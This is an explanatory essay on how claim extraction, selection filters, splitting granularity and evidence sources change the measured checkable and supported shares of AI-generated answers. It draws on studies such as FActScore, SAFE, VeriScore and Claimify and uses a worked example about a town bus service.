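# How splitting and rewriting claims changes the share of AI text that can be checked

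## What does it mean to say that part of an AI answer can be checked?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs that mix facts, guesses and advice. Researchers who want to know how far to trust such an answer usually split it into short statements, or claims, and compare each one with evidence. This works only for checkable claims, meaning those that evidence could show to be true or false, whether or not anyone has looked for it. For example, a claim about what a town spent is checkable because a ledger could confirm or refute it, but a claim about what the town ought to do is not. The checkable share is the number of checkable units in an answer divided by its total number of units, where a unit may be a sentence, a claim or the whole answer.

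Two people can work out this share for the same answer, arrive at very different numbers, and both have done the job properly. The published tools certainly disagree. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran several of them on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, with the same language model doing the work each time. The share of sentences in which a tool found a claim ran from 40.4% to 98.7%. Some of that gap is plain error by the tools. But careful human readers can end up far apart too, as an invented answer about a town's bus service shows:

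> Northby's Saturday bus carried 4,100 passengers in 2025, down from 5,000 in 2024. It cost the town $61,500 in 2025, or $15 a passenger. Ridership fell because the fare went up in January. The service is a poor use of public money. The town should end it.

These five sentences contain nine atomic claims, meaning short statements that each carry one piece of information.

| No. | Claim | Sentence | Would town records settle it? |
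|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bus carried 4,100 passengers in 2025 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | It carried 5,000 passengers in 2024 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | It carried fewer in 2025 than in 2024 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | It cost the town $61,500 in 2025 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | That came to $15 a passenger | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | The fare rose in January | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | The fare rise caused the fall in ridership | 3 | No |
| 8 | The service is a poor use of public money | 4 | No |
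| 9 | The town should end the service | 5 | No |

Passenger counts, accounts and fare notices would settle claims 1 to 6, so the checkable share is 6 of 9, or 67%. Someone who counts sentences, and is content with any checkable piece in a sentence, gets 3 of 5, or 60%, because the third sentence mentions the fare rise. Someone who wants everything in the sentence to be checkable has to drop the third one, since the records do not show why people stopped riding. That leaves 2 of 5, or 40%. With the whole answer as the unit, the figure can only be 100% or 0%, depending on which of those two rules applies. Nobody here has misread the answer or got a sum wrong. (The list of nine is a choice as well: claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2, and another reader might leave it out.)

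### From an answer to a score

Automatic systems follow roughly the same steps. A program, now usually a language model with written instructions, splits the answer into sentences and the sentences into claims. It selects the claims worth checking, which for Northby might mean dropping the last two as opinion and advice. It adds context so that each claim can be looked up on its own, changing "It cost the town $61,500" to "Northby's Saturday bus cost the town $61,500 in 2025". It then searches for evidence on the web or in a fixed collection of documents, a step called retrieval. A judge, often a second language model, compares each claim with the search results and labels it. Finally, the program combines the labels into one score, in the simplest case the fraction of claims labeled "supported".

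The order of the steps varies, and some systems combine several of them. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a tool, VeriFastScore, that extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass of the model. *EAVer* (2026) still calls the fixed sequence of splitting, searching and verifying the common approach, but proposes training one agent to group related claims and decide whether each group needs a search.

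The design took its current form in two systems. The first is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, started from the observation that a sentence is too coarse a unit: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on the sentence would hide something either way. They scored atomic facts instead. For an answer y and a knowledge source C, the score is

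f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y),

and a model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it did not decline to answer.

The study tested this by having three systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of atomic facts for each biography, and a second group labelled every fact Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant, using English Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. These scores include Irrelevant facts in the denominator. Excluding those facts raises PerplexityAI's score to roughly 85%, with the same biographies and labels.

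Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions, and they warn against using the score on nuanced, open-ended or debatable material. The score would suit the Northby answer poorly, because the answer's last three claims break the first assumption and the second would give "the town should end it" the same weight as a passenger count.

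SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) explain in *VERISCORE* that this created a new problem. FActScore could check a claim like "His notable film credits include The Game" because it already had the right person's Wikipedia page, but a Google query has to include his name. SAFE therefore extracts claims with a prompt almost unchanged from FActScore's, then uses a language model to replace the vague references in each claim and to judge whether the claim is relevant to the question. It searches Google only for the relevant claims.

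The relevance check is a weak point. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. They also object that both systems treat everything in a text as checkable, including jokes and opinions. Their own tool, VeriScore, tries to extract only verifiable claims about events and states, so its final number depends largely on how it selects claims.

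### Three quantities that look alike

The final score is the supported share, also called factual precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims the system extracted. It differs from the checkable share, though the two are easily confused and can be equal. Suppose the town's records confirm claims 1 to 6, and a system extracts all nine claims and marks any it cannot settle as unsupported. Its supported share is 6 of 9, the same as the checkable share. Now suppose the 2024 count was actually 4,800. Claim 2 is then false and claim 3 is still true, so the supported share drops to 5 of 9. The checkable share stays at 6 of 9, because a false passenger count can be checked just as well as a true one.

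Filtering moves the supported share in the other direction. With the original figures, a system that discards claims 7, 8 and 9 before judging reports 6 of 6, or 100%. An overcautious system that extracts only claims 1 and 4 also reports 100%, or 2 of 2. The two systems differ in coverage, the share of the original text that at least one extracted claim captures. The first covers all six checkable claims, while the second covers two, or 33%.

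Claim-extraction tools differ widely in coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into distinct pieces of information, marked each piece as verifiable or not, and checked which ones the extracted claims captured. VeriScore captured 56.1% of the verifiable pieces, and a tool named DnD captured 92.2%. But DnD extracted almost everything, which makes high coverage easy to reach. It left out only about a fifth of the unverifiable pieces, while VeriScore left out nearly all of them.

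The denominators also depend on how a system splits sentences. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that the same biographies receive different FActScores under different splitting methods. The share of claims that are supported is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the claims were extracted, and comparing two such shares from different systems is even harder.

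### Checkable how, and with what?

The word "checkable" itself has at least three meanings in this work, and they give Northby different shares.

The loosest standard is that a claim can be checked in principle. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to count a statement if it could be objectively verified and was specific enough for a fact-checker to know how to find relevant evidence. The annotators were told not to look for that evidence or ask whether it existed. Claim 7 is a borderline case under this standard. A survey of former riders, or a comparison with a similar town that held its fares steady, would provide evidence on whether the fare rise drove people away. A generous reader could count the claim and report that 7 of 9, or 78%, can be checked.

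In practice, the question is often whether a claim can be checked with the evidence at hand. The baseline of 67% assumes access to all the relevant town records. A checker who has only the 2025 passenger count and the 2025 accounts can settle claims 1, 4 and 5, so the checkable share of the same answer falls to 3 of 9. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) makes the point formally by defining the label "not enough information" as a description of a claim together with a set of evidence, never of the claim alone.

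In the strictest sense, a claim can be checked if any person or program could follow a mechanical procedure and reach the same verdict without using judgment. Claims 3 and 5 can be checked this way using only the figures in the answer, since 4,100 is less than 5,000 and $61,500 divided by 4,100 is $15. By this standard, 2 of the 9 claims, or 22%, can be checked. The test is useful for catching slips, but it is limited because the arithmetic would still be correct if someone had made up all the figures.

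### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find evidence for a claim gives a judge little information about whether the claim is true, yet many scoring systems treat such a claim the same as a false one. For example, Min and colleagues list among PerplexityAI's errors the statement that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). They label it Not-supported because Faye's Wikipedia page and the film's page don't mention each other. Inferring from a missing mention that a claim is false is fair for a notable film role, but much shakier for another entry on the same list, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity.

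Song and colleagues had human annotators compare 320 extracted claims with Google results. The annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". In this sample, only 16 of the 144 "unsupported" claims had any evidence against them, and 7 of those 16 also had evidence in their favor. The researchers searched longer by hand for evidence on 15 inconclusive claims. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to verify, and could not settle the other eleven.

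The share of claims marked as supported depends heavily on where the system looks for evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked claims from machine-written biographies against web search and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered the supported share by about twenty points for models that wrote at length. Two people also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its "supported" verdicts are much more reliable than its "unsupported" ones.

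The obvious remedy is a third label, and it makes a large difference to the headline. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had the model gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They sampled 1,000, found Wikipedia pages for 567 of the subjects, and sorted the claims in those articles into 68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If the unsettled claims are left out of the denominator, the score is 97.1%. (They average article by article, which is why the figures do not divide exactly.)

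As the subjects grew more obscure, the unsettled share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or less. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the rise to gaps in the reference works, not to the model asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because they fit equally well with a model that makes more mistakes where Wikipedia has nothing to refute them with.

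According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a missing entry in the records can justify a "no", but only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. A full list of Northby's fare changes with nothing under January would refute claim 6. A newspaper archive with no story about a January fare change would be insufficient, as would a complete list for the wrong year.

Automatic judges are bad at recognizing when evidence does not settle a claim. In the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in checking real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). Qiu and colleagues trained a verifier on examples in which "not enough information" always came with a blank placeholder where the evidence should be. The verifier recognized new placeholders perfectly, but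 it recognized none of 54 cases in which the evidence was on topic and did not settle the claim. Across their training set-ups, most of the errors on such cases were verdicts of "supported", which count in the answer's favor.

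## Who decides which sentences contain something checkable?

A step called selection determines which sentences of an answer contain anything checkable and how to handle a sentence that is half fact and half opinion. The judge evaluates only claims that pass this step. A language model usually does the selection, following a page or two of instructions written by a researcher. Selection can substantially change the checkable share before anyone has looked at any evidence.

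FActScore and SAFE do little to filter out sentences that contain nothing checkable. This does little harm in a biography, where most sentences report something that happened. But SAFE is also used on other subjects, and its relevance check screens out only off-topic claims. Song and colleagues had three annotators read the claims SAFE extracted from forum posts, web pages and chatbot answers, and the annotators complained of entries such as "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number".

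### Only events and states

Song and colleagues built VeriScore in response. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with enough detail, such as place and time, for a reader to identify the real people and things in it. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in 1993, while a state is a condition that holds, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. VeriScore's model reads a text one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later one for context, and skips advice, fiction and opinion.

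They call this a working definition, and it leaves gaps. They cannot say whether one of their own examples, a sentence in which a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation, describes one state or an event and two states. The grandfather's television is also hard to classify. Assembling a TV is an event by any normal standard, and it either happened or it didn't, but the annotators objected because it was somebody's personal experience. This suggests that they were also asking whether a stranger could look it up.

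Still, VeriScore extracts far fewer claims per sentence from fiction than from factual text, as one would hope. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 respond to 200 prompts from each of eight collections, and divided the number of claims in each response by the number of sentences. The average was 0.03 for short stories, 0.92 for ShareGPT (conversations people had with ChatGPT), 1.71 for simple explanations, 2.08 for biographies and 2.31 for continuations of recent non-fiction books. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so VeriScore found about one claim per story.

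The figures 0.92 and 2.31 are numbers of claims divided by numbers of sentences. This ratio can exceed 1, and it rises whenever a tool splits sentences more finely, so 0.92 does not mean "92% checkable". The ratio also doesn't show how the claims are spread across sentences. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran VeriScore on their Copilot answers, it extracted 7,475 claims from 6,490 sentences, or 1.15 per sentence, yet nearly 60% of the sentences yielded no claim. The Northby answer has six checkable claims in five sentences, a ratio of 1.2, but at most 60% of its sentences contain a checkable claim.

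Three annotators who compared the two tools side by side strongly preferred VeriScore. Each saw two lists of claims for each of 120 texts and chose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. They chose SAFE's list in 26 of the 360 comparisons, though SAFE ran without its relevance check to save time and money. Useless claims such as "3.2 is a number" are easier to notice than missing ones, so the annotators may have rewarded VeriScore for dropping useless claims without noticing what else it had dropped.

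### One sentence at a time through Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson measured what the tools dropped as part of testing their own tool, Claimify, which selects sentences in a separate stage. A model receives the user's question, one sentence of the answer and the five sentences on either side, and classifies the sentence by whether it contains a specific, verifiable proposition. Claimify discards sentences that don't.

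If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, the model rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part. One sentence says a neutron star spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. Another says that logging and mining threaten certain organisms, which may not survive much longer without conservation. The model removes the claim about survival, which is speculation. It judges each sentence three times, and the sentence goes forward if at least two runs find something verifiable.

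The next stage handles ambiguity. The model judges whether a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on what the sentence means. If they would, the model writes that meaning into the sentence. If they wouldn't, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. For example, one Copilot answer listed "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". This could mean that Taniguchi announced the winner or that Taniguchi won, so Claimify discards the whole item, including the date.

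The model then splits what remains into separate claims. In 0.8% of cases it finds no claims, and the sentence is grouped with those that have no verifiable content.

The ambiguous sentences make the checkable share hard to compute. They aren't opinion, and they may contain many facts. Keeping them in the denominator counts them as uncheckable, but removing them makes the result look clearer than it is.

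### What people counted as checkable

To score the tools, Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label whether each of the 6,490 sentences in the 396 answers contained a factual claim. All three knew the field, and one was an author of the paper. They practiced on 18 answers in two rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Two of them then independently labeled each of the other 378 answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.44 in the first round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the final round. For the 82% of final-round sentences on which both annotators felt confident, it was 0.86.

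An initial agreement of 0.44 is low for specialists using the same written guidelines. Some of the later agreement probably came from the discussions, in which three colleagues settled on a shared way of reading borderline sentences, though another three might have settled on a different one. When two annotators still disagreed at the end, the author chose the label.

By these labels, 63% of the 5,900 sentences contained a factual claim. The rest were mostly fragments, preambles and references, along with some sentences that Claimify had thrown out as ambiguous.

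Recall and specificity measure how well a tool matches the labels. Recall is the share of sentences with a factual claim in which the tool found one. Specificity is the share of sentences without a factual claim in which the tool found none. The last column below applies both rates to 1,000 sentences, of which 630 contain a factual claim and 370 do not.

| Tool | Recall | Specificity | Sentences selected per 1,000 |
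|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 435 |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 635 |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 973 |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 987 |

VeriScore rarely selects a sentence it shouldn't, but it misses about a third of the sentences it should select. DnD and SAFE miss almost none because they select almost every sentence. Their prompts had no instruction for handling sentences without claims, which explains their low specificity more than bad judgment by the model does. DnD agreed with the human labels 63.7% of the time, compared with 63% for a tool that selected every sentence.

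Claimify selects 635 sentences as containing a claim, very close to the human total of 630. This is partly luck, because it misses about 38 sentences that contain a claim and selects about 43 that don't, and these errors nearly cancel. A tool can therefore report the right share of checkable sentences for a set of answers while misclassifying 8% of the sentences.

Claimify also had an advantage because its selection prompt and the annotators' guidelines share several example sentences almost word for word. Both, for example, list "Technological progress should be inclusive" as a sentence to reject. The other tools followed different rules, and some of VeriScore's misses may be sentences that its stricter definition is meant to exclude.

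The tools differed just as much in the number of claims they extracted from the same answers. After Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates and malformed entries, VeriScore had 7,420 claims, Claimify 12,406, SAFE 22,786 and DnD 27,717. Selection accounts for more of the gap between VeriScore and DnD than splitting does. DnD took claims from about 2.4 times as many sentences as VeriScore and extracted about 1.6 times as many claims per sentence.

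Counting by sentence can also hide differences in what tools extract. For example, given the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", one tool extracts the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another extracts the two numbers. Both get full credit for finding a claim in the sentence, although the first kept the opinion and dropped the numbers.

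Metropolitansky and Larson's coverage figures avoid this problem by counting smaller pieces of information, which they call elements. Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable elements and left out 88.8% of the unverifiable ones. SAFE captured 87.4% of the verifiable elements but left out only 26.2% of the unverifiable ones.

Counting by element instead of by sentence reverses the ranking of VeriScore and DnD. VeriScore was right about 79.0% of sentences and DnD about 63.7%, but DnD was right about 76.9% of elements and VeriScore about 64.7%. The published rates imply that about 79% of the elements were verifiable, compared with 63% of the sentences, so a method that accepts nearly everything as verifiable, as DnD does, is wrong less often when elements are counted. One weakness of the element count is that it leaves out almost a fifth of the sentences, because the language model that labeled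 the elements and the human annotators disagreed about whether those sentences contained anything verifiable.

### Other prompts, other rules

Claimify's rules are one set among many, and they reject "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a paper on training models to make fewer things up, uses a prompt that accepts statements hedged with "may be" or "could be" if documentation or a reputable report supports the association they describe.

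*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) borrows a test that treats speculation about the future as unverifiable unless it contains an explicit condition. Under this test, "If the fare falls, Northby's ridership will recover" is verifiable but "Northby's ridership will recover" is not, even though no town record could settle either claim.

The rule on causes matters most for Northby. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists causal claims among the claims to extract, so the claim that the fare rise drove passengers away is counted. A judge who has only the town's records has to leave it unverified.

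The broadest rule here is in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools such as web search. Its prompt tells the model to extract any assertion that could be true or false, and to extract too much rather than too little. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, uses a narrower rule. Its extractor takes only the specific fact from a sentence that is otherwise generic, and it can return no claims for a whole summary.

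Sometimes the only selection rule is a limit on the number of claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) extracts at most ten claims from an answer, and fewer if the answer has only one or two sentences. The responses that Song and colleagues tested averaged about 20 sentences, excluding stories. At that length, the cap allows one claim for every two sentences, and the prompt contains no rule about which to keep.

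A quota can also shape the claims people write. In *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2025) assembled a dataset of about 4,400 Wikipedia sentences. The original annotators were told to write two to five claims for each sentence, and they typically wrote four. Those claims contained only about 67% of the words that name people, places and other entities in the sentences. Ullrich and colleagues argue that a good set of claims differs from task to task, so they score tools against human examples and avoid general rules about what to include.

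Some papers judge checkability on a scale or from search results, rather than making a yes-or-no decision about wording. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, has a model rate each article from 1 (pure opinion) to 5 (densely packed with falsifiable assertions). *RAVE* (2025) searches the web first, then uses the relevance and credibility of the results to decide whether a claim is verifiable. This brings the decision closer to what a fact-checker can do, but the same claim could count as checkable with one search engine and uncheckable with another.

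### When the filter removes the conclusion

Rules that exclude opinion and interpretation can easily remove the point of an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that a high-level conclusion to the preceding sentences usually contains no verifiable claim, and Claimify's prompt has a similar rule. One example in the annotator guidelines begins with "Therefore" and argues, from one woman's experience at a networking club, that industry events can help new ventures. According to the guidelines, the verifiable part is "Jane had an experience at the Tech Networking Club", which keeps part of the premise but omits the inference.

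Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, deliberately discard reasoning. Their benchmark, MuRGAT, consists of questions about videos, and the model has to cite the exact moment in the picture or sound that supports each observation in its answer. Before the citations are checked, a filter keeps only sentences about things a viewer could see or hear. In their worked example, it drops the last sentence, which begins "Therefore" and concludes that a statement is incorrect. Their annotators had a similar rule for atomic facts, and one of the examples to discard was the answer to the question, "Therefore, Option A is correct."

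MuRGAT loses little by exempting reasoning from citation, because its questions are multiple choice and Wan and colleagues score the chosen option separately. They also have a good reason for the exemption. When they had models add citations to finished answers on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, the models tended to cite arbitrary moments in the video for abstract steps. But an open question, such as whether a town should keep its bus, has no answer key, so if a filter removes the "therefore" sentence, no other part of the score covers it.

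People also find this boundary hard to draw. Two annotators who judged whether each atomic fact in the MuRGAT answers was verifiable agreed 73.7% of the time. Wan and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to one annotator missing a subtle claim, so they kept every fact that either annotator had accepted. By their count, requiring both to accept a fact would have removed 216 facts, or 15.2% of the dataset. The choice between the two rules, described in an appendix, changes the amount of checkable material by about as much as many of the differences between models that such benchmarks report.

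They then tested how well language models reproduce the human labels, once by sentence and once by atomic fact. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on which a model that accepts everything gets 50%. These are the results with the simplest prompt, which asks for a verdict and no reasoning:

| Model | By sentence | By atomic fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.0% | 68.2% |
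| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 75.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro was the only model that did not do better by sentence with this prompt. With the two prompts that asked for reasoning first, all five models did better by sentence, by 1.1 to 11.2 points. Gemini-3-Pro had the best result overall, 84.2%, when judging sentences. Wan and colleagues consider the two levels comparable and use sentences because that costs much less.

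The average gap of about five points looks real, since it has the same direction in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the individual figures are unreliable. The annotated answers appear to have contained only 37 sentences with nothing verifiable, so a single sentence can move a sentence-level score by more than a point. The labels for atomic facts come from the generous "either annotator" rule, so a model whose labels matched the stricter annotator's would score lower. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, although it is hard to say what a perfect score would mean when the annotators disagreed on a quarter of the facts.

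### The case for filtering

Song and colleagues argue that extracting everything and leaving the judge to evaluate it unfairly penalizes answers. One of their examples explains a plant pigment with the line "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". A system that extracts this comparison will penalize it as it would a false date. A model that explains things with analogies, or gives advice when asked, would then look less truthful than one that recites facts.

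*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations. Its checking system, VERIFY, labels each piece of an answer by type, such as fact, claim, instruction, question or disclaimer, and checks only the facts and claims. A "claim" here is a statement that may be partly subjective and needs more context, such as that the difference between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had a lower proportion of unsupported statements, but the highest proportion that VERIFY could not decide. The researchers attributed this to the model's frequent use of words like "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". On the hardest prompts, its share of supported statements was 68.6%, compared with 70.1% for a Llama model less than a fifth of its size.

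VERIFY's filter lets some doubtful material through as well. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two annotators review each of 4,467 pieces from 160 answers, after the system had selected the pieces and rewritten them to stand alone. Both annotators accepted 82.6% as verifiable and self-contained. For each of the rest, at least one annotator doubted that it could be checked or found it unclear what it referred to.

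The share of claims rated as supported depends heavily on the system used. For GPT-4o's answers to the hardest prompts, it was 57.1% with FActScore, 67.4% with SAFE, 75.7% with VERIFY and 87.4% with Factcheck-GPT. The systems differ in how they split text and judge evidence, as well as in which sentences they select to check, so selection explains only some of that 30-point range.

With the Northby answer, we can change the filter and keep everything else the same. Suppose again that the town's records confirm claims 1 to 6 and a judge marks any other claim as unsupported.

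| What the filter removes | Claims left | Supported share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 67% |
| The recommendation (claim 9) | 8 | 75% |
| The recommendation and the opinion (8 and 9) | 7 | 86% |
| The recommendation, the opinion and the cause (7, 8 and 9) | 6 | 100% |

There is a reasonable argument for every row. The first lowers the answer's percentage for offering advice, even though nothing in it is false. The second is roughly what VERIFY's types would give if "a poor use of public money" counted as a context-dependent claim and "The town should end it" as an instruction. The third excludes opinion and advice, as is common, but keeps the causal claim, which is the one most likely to be wrong. The last includes only claims the records can settle, and it would still be 100% if the answer had used those figures to argue for a second bus.

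## What happens to the share when text is split more finely?

Splitting sentences into claims changes the checkable share whenever checkable sentences break into more or fewer pieces than the others do. Suppose a fraction s of the sentences in an answer is checkable, each uncheckable sentence yields k claims, and each checkable one yields r times as many. In an answer of N sentences, the checkable ones yield sN × rk claims and the rest yield (1 − s)N × k. N and k cancel, which leaves

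claim-level share = sr / (sr + 1 − s).

The annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in the Copilot answers. With s = 0.63, the claim-level share is 46% if r is 0.5, 63% if r is 1, and 84% if r is 3, even though the answers and the judgments about which sentences are checkable stay the same. The sentence-level odds are 63 to 37, or about 1.7, and splitting multiplies them by r.

The formula assumes that every claim in a checkable sentence is checkable, so it overstates the share when a sentence mixes checkable and uncheckable claims. Three of Northby's five sentences contain something checkable and yield seven claims in total, while the other two yield one each. With s at 0.6 and r at about 2.3, the formula gives 7 of 9 claims, or 78%. The correct share is 6 of 9, or 67%, because the third sentence also contains the uncheckable claim about why ridership fell. Multiplying the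 formula's result by 6/7, the fraction of the seven claims that are checkable, corrects the error.

### Do factual sentences really split into more pieces?

There is good reason to expect r to be above 1, because a factual sentence tends to include who did something, how many, where and when, and a tool can turn each of these details into a separate claim. For example, Northby's first sentence has two passenger counts and two years, while "The town should end it" has no such details to split off.

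Sentences vary in how many claims they yield. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used FActScore's prompt to split 4,903 sentences from summaries and got an average of 4.72 claims per sentence, with a standard deviation of 1.63. A sentence one standard deviation above the average therefore yields about twice as many claims as a sentence one below it. But these figures don't show whether the sentences with more claims were more checkable.

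The counts published by Metropolitansky and Larson allow a rough estimate of r for DnD and SAFE, which extract claims from nearly every sentence. A tool that rejects uncheckable sentences extracts no claims from them, so r can't be measured for it. People labeled 63% of the sentences factual. Those sentences produced about 66% of DnD's claims and 68% of SAFE's, counting only claims that followed from their source text. That puts r at about 1.1 for DnD and 1.3 for SAFE.

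This effect is smaller than the argument about names and dates suggests, and it may not exist. The estimate leaves out claims that did not follow from the source, which were 11% of DnD's output. If all of those came from non-factual sentences, DnD's r would be about 0.8. One likely reason the effect is small is that chatbot advice can be long and detailed. One Copilot answer recommends public transportation, walking or biking over renting a car or taking a taxi, and a tool can split that into as many pieces as a sentence about a battle.

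The value of r also depends on the tool. Metropolitansky and Larson drew a finer list of "elements" from most of the same sentences, and about 79% of those elements were verifiable. If 63% of the sentences they used were factual, r would have to be at least 2.2.

### The same biographies, split six ways

An early study by Wanner and colleagues measured how much the splitting method matters. They took existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and split all 6,000 texts with several methods. Four of the methods prompt a language model with an instruction and some worked examples. PredPatt extracts pieces from a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and a language model then turns them into readable English. The CoNLL-U method gives the language model the grammatical analysis along with the instruction.

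| Method | Claims per biography | Claims the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian and neo-Davidsonian | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Chen | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's own | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| CoNLL-U | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The third column shows how many claims per biography come from the text rather than being invented during splitting. Wanner and colleagues call this number DecompScore. The last column compares all the claims with Wikipedia.

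The method that produces the most claims draws on the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Donald Davidson. Russell held that the simplest facts are that one individual has a property or that individuals are related to each other. Davidson analyzed sentences about actions as descriptions of events, and his successors split such sentences into separate statements about the event. The method splits "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" into five claims: he was born, his birth occurred in Gongju, it occurred in South Korea, it occurred in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea.

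Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences this way by hand and used them in place of the examples in FActScore's prompt. This raised the average number of claims from 32.6 to 43.5. The wording of the instruction seemed to matter much less, so the researcher who writes the examples largely decides how finely the tool splits text.

Wanner and colleagues recommend the method with the highest DecompScore, provided that its output also looks good when read. They argue that small claims make it easier to find exactly which part of a sentence is wrong. But DecompScore counts supported claims, so it rises with any extra claim that the sentence implies, however little that claim adds. One of their hand-written examples splits a sentence about studying theater into several claims, including "He studied". A tool could raise its DecompScore by adding more claims like that one. They acknowledge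 that they don't know what the best score for a passage would be.

The largest and smallest sets of claims both give a FActScore of 33.0%, so doubling the number of claims did not change the average. This is partly a coincidence, since the finer method lowered GPT-4's score from 54.8% to 51.1% and raised that of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, from 35.1% to 38.9%. It also changed some rankings. InstructGPT scored slightly higher than Alpaca 65B with WiCE's splitting, 43.2% to 42.8%, but was almost four points behind with the finer method. PredPatt's low score is mostly due to bad output, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

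The same error can lower the score by different amounts, depending on what share of the claims contain it. One of the biographies says that the mathematician John Nash earned his bachelor's and master's degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. Suppose the year were wrong and the rest of the sentence were right. WiCE's method puts the year in two of its four claims, so the sentence would score 50%. The Russellian method puts it in three of nine, so the score would be 67%. FActScore's own method builds up the sentence in overlapping steps and adds the year only in the last of nine claims, so the score would be 89%.

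Splitting text more finely can raise or lower the checkable share. Another sentence gives the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death, then praises his "rich legacy of suspenseful and thrilling films". If claims about his death count as checkable and those about his legacy count as praise, WiCE's method gives 2 checkable claims out of 5, or 40%. The Russellian method gives 2 out of 8, or 25%, because it separates "suspenseful" from "thrilling" but keeps the date in one piece. Wanner and colleagues also split the sentence by hand, separating the month, day and year. Their list gives 6 out of 15, again 40%.

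### Where should splitting stop?

An atomic claim is meant to carry one piece of information, but nothing in a sentence determines how much counts as one piece. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits easily into one claim for each state. They point out that someone could also extract the claims that some state has such a ban, that California has banned something, and that "California exists". They left atomicity out of their evaluation for this reason.

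The Russellian method doesn't split text as far as "California exists" because Wanner and colleagues made the sensible choice not to count existence as a property. They point out that a sentence about the detective Allan Pinkerton and one about Sherlock Holmes look alike, and nothing in the wording shows that only Pinkerton existed.

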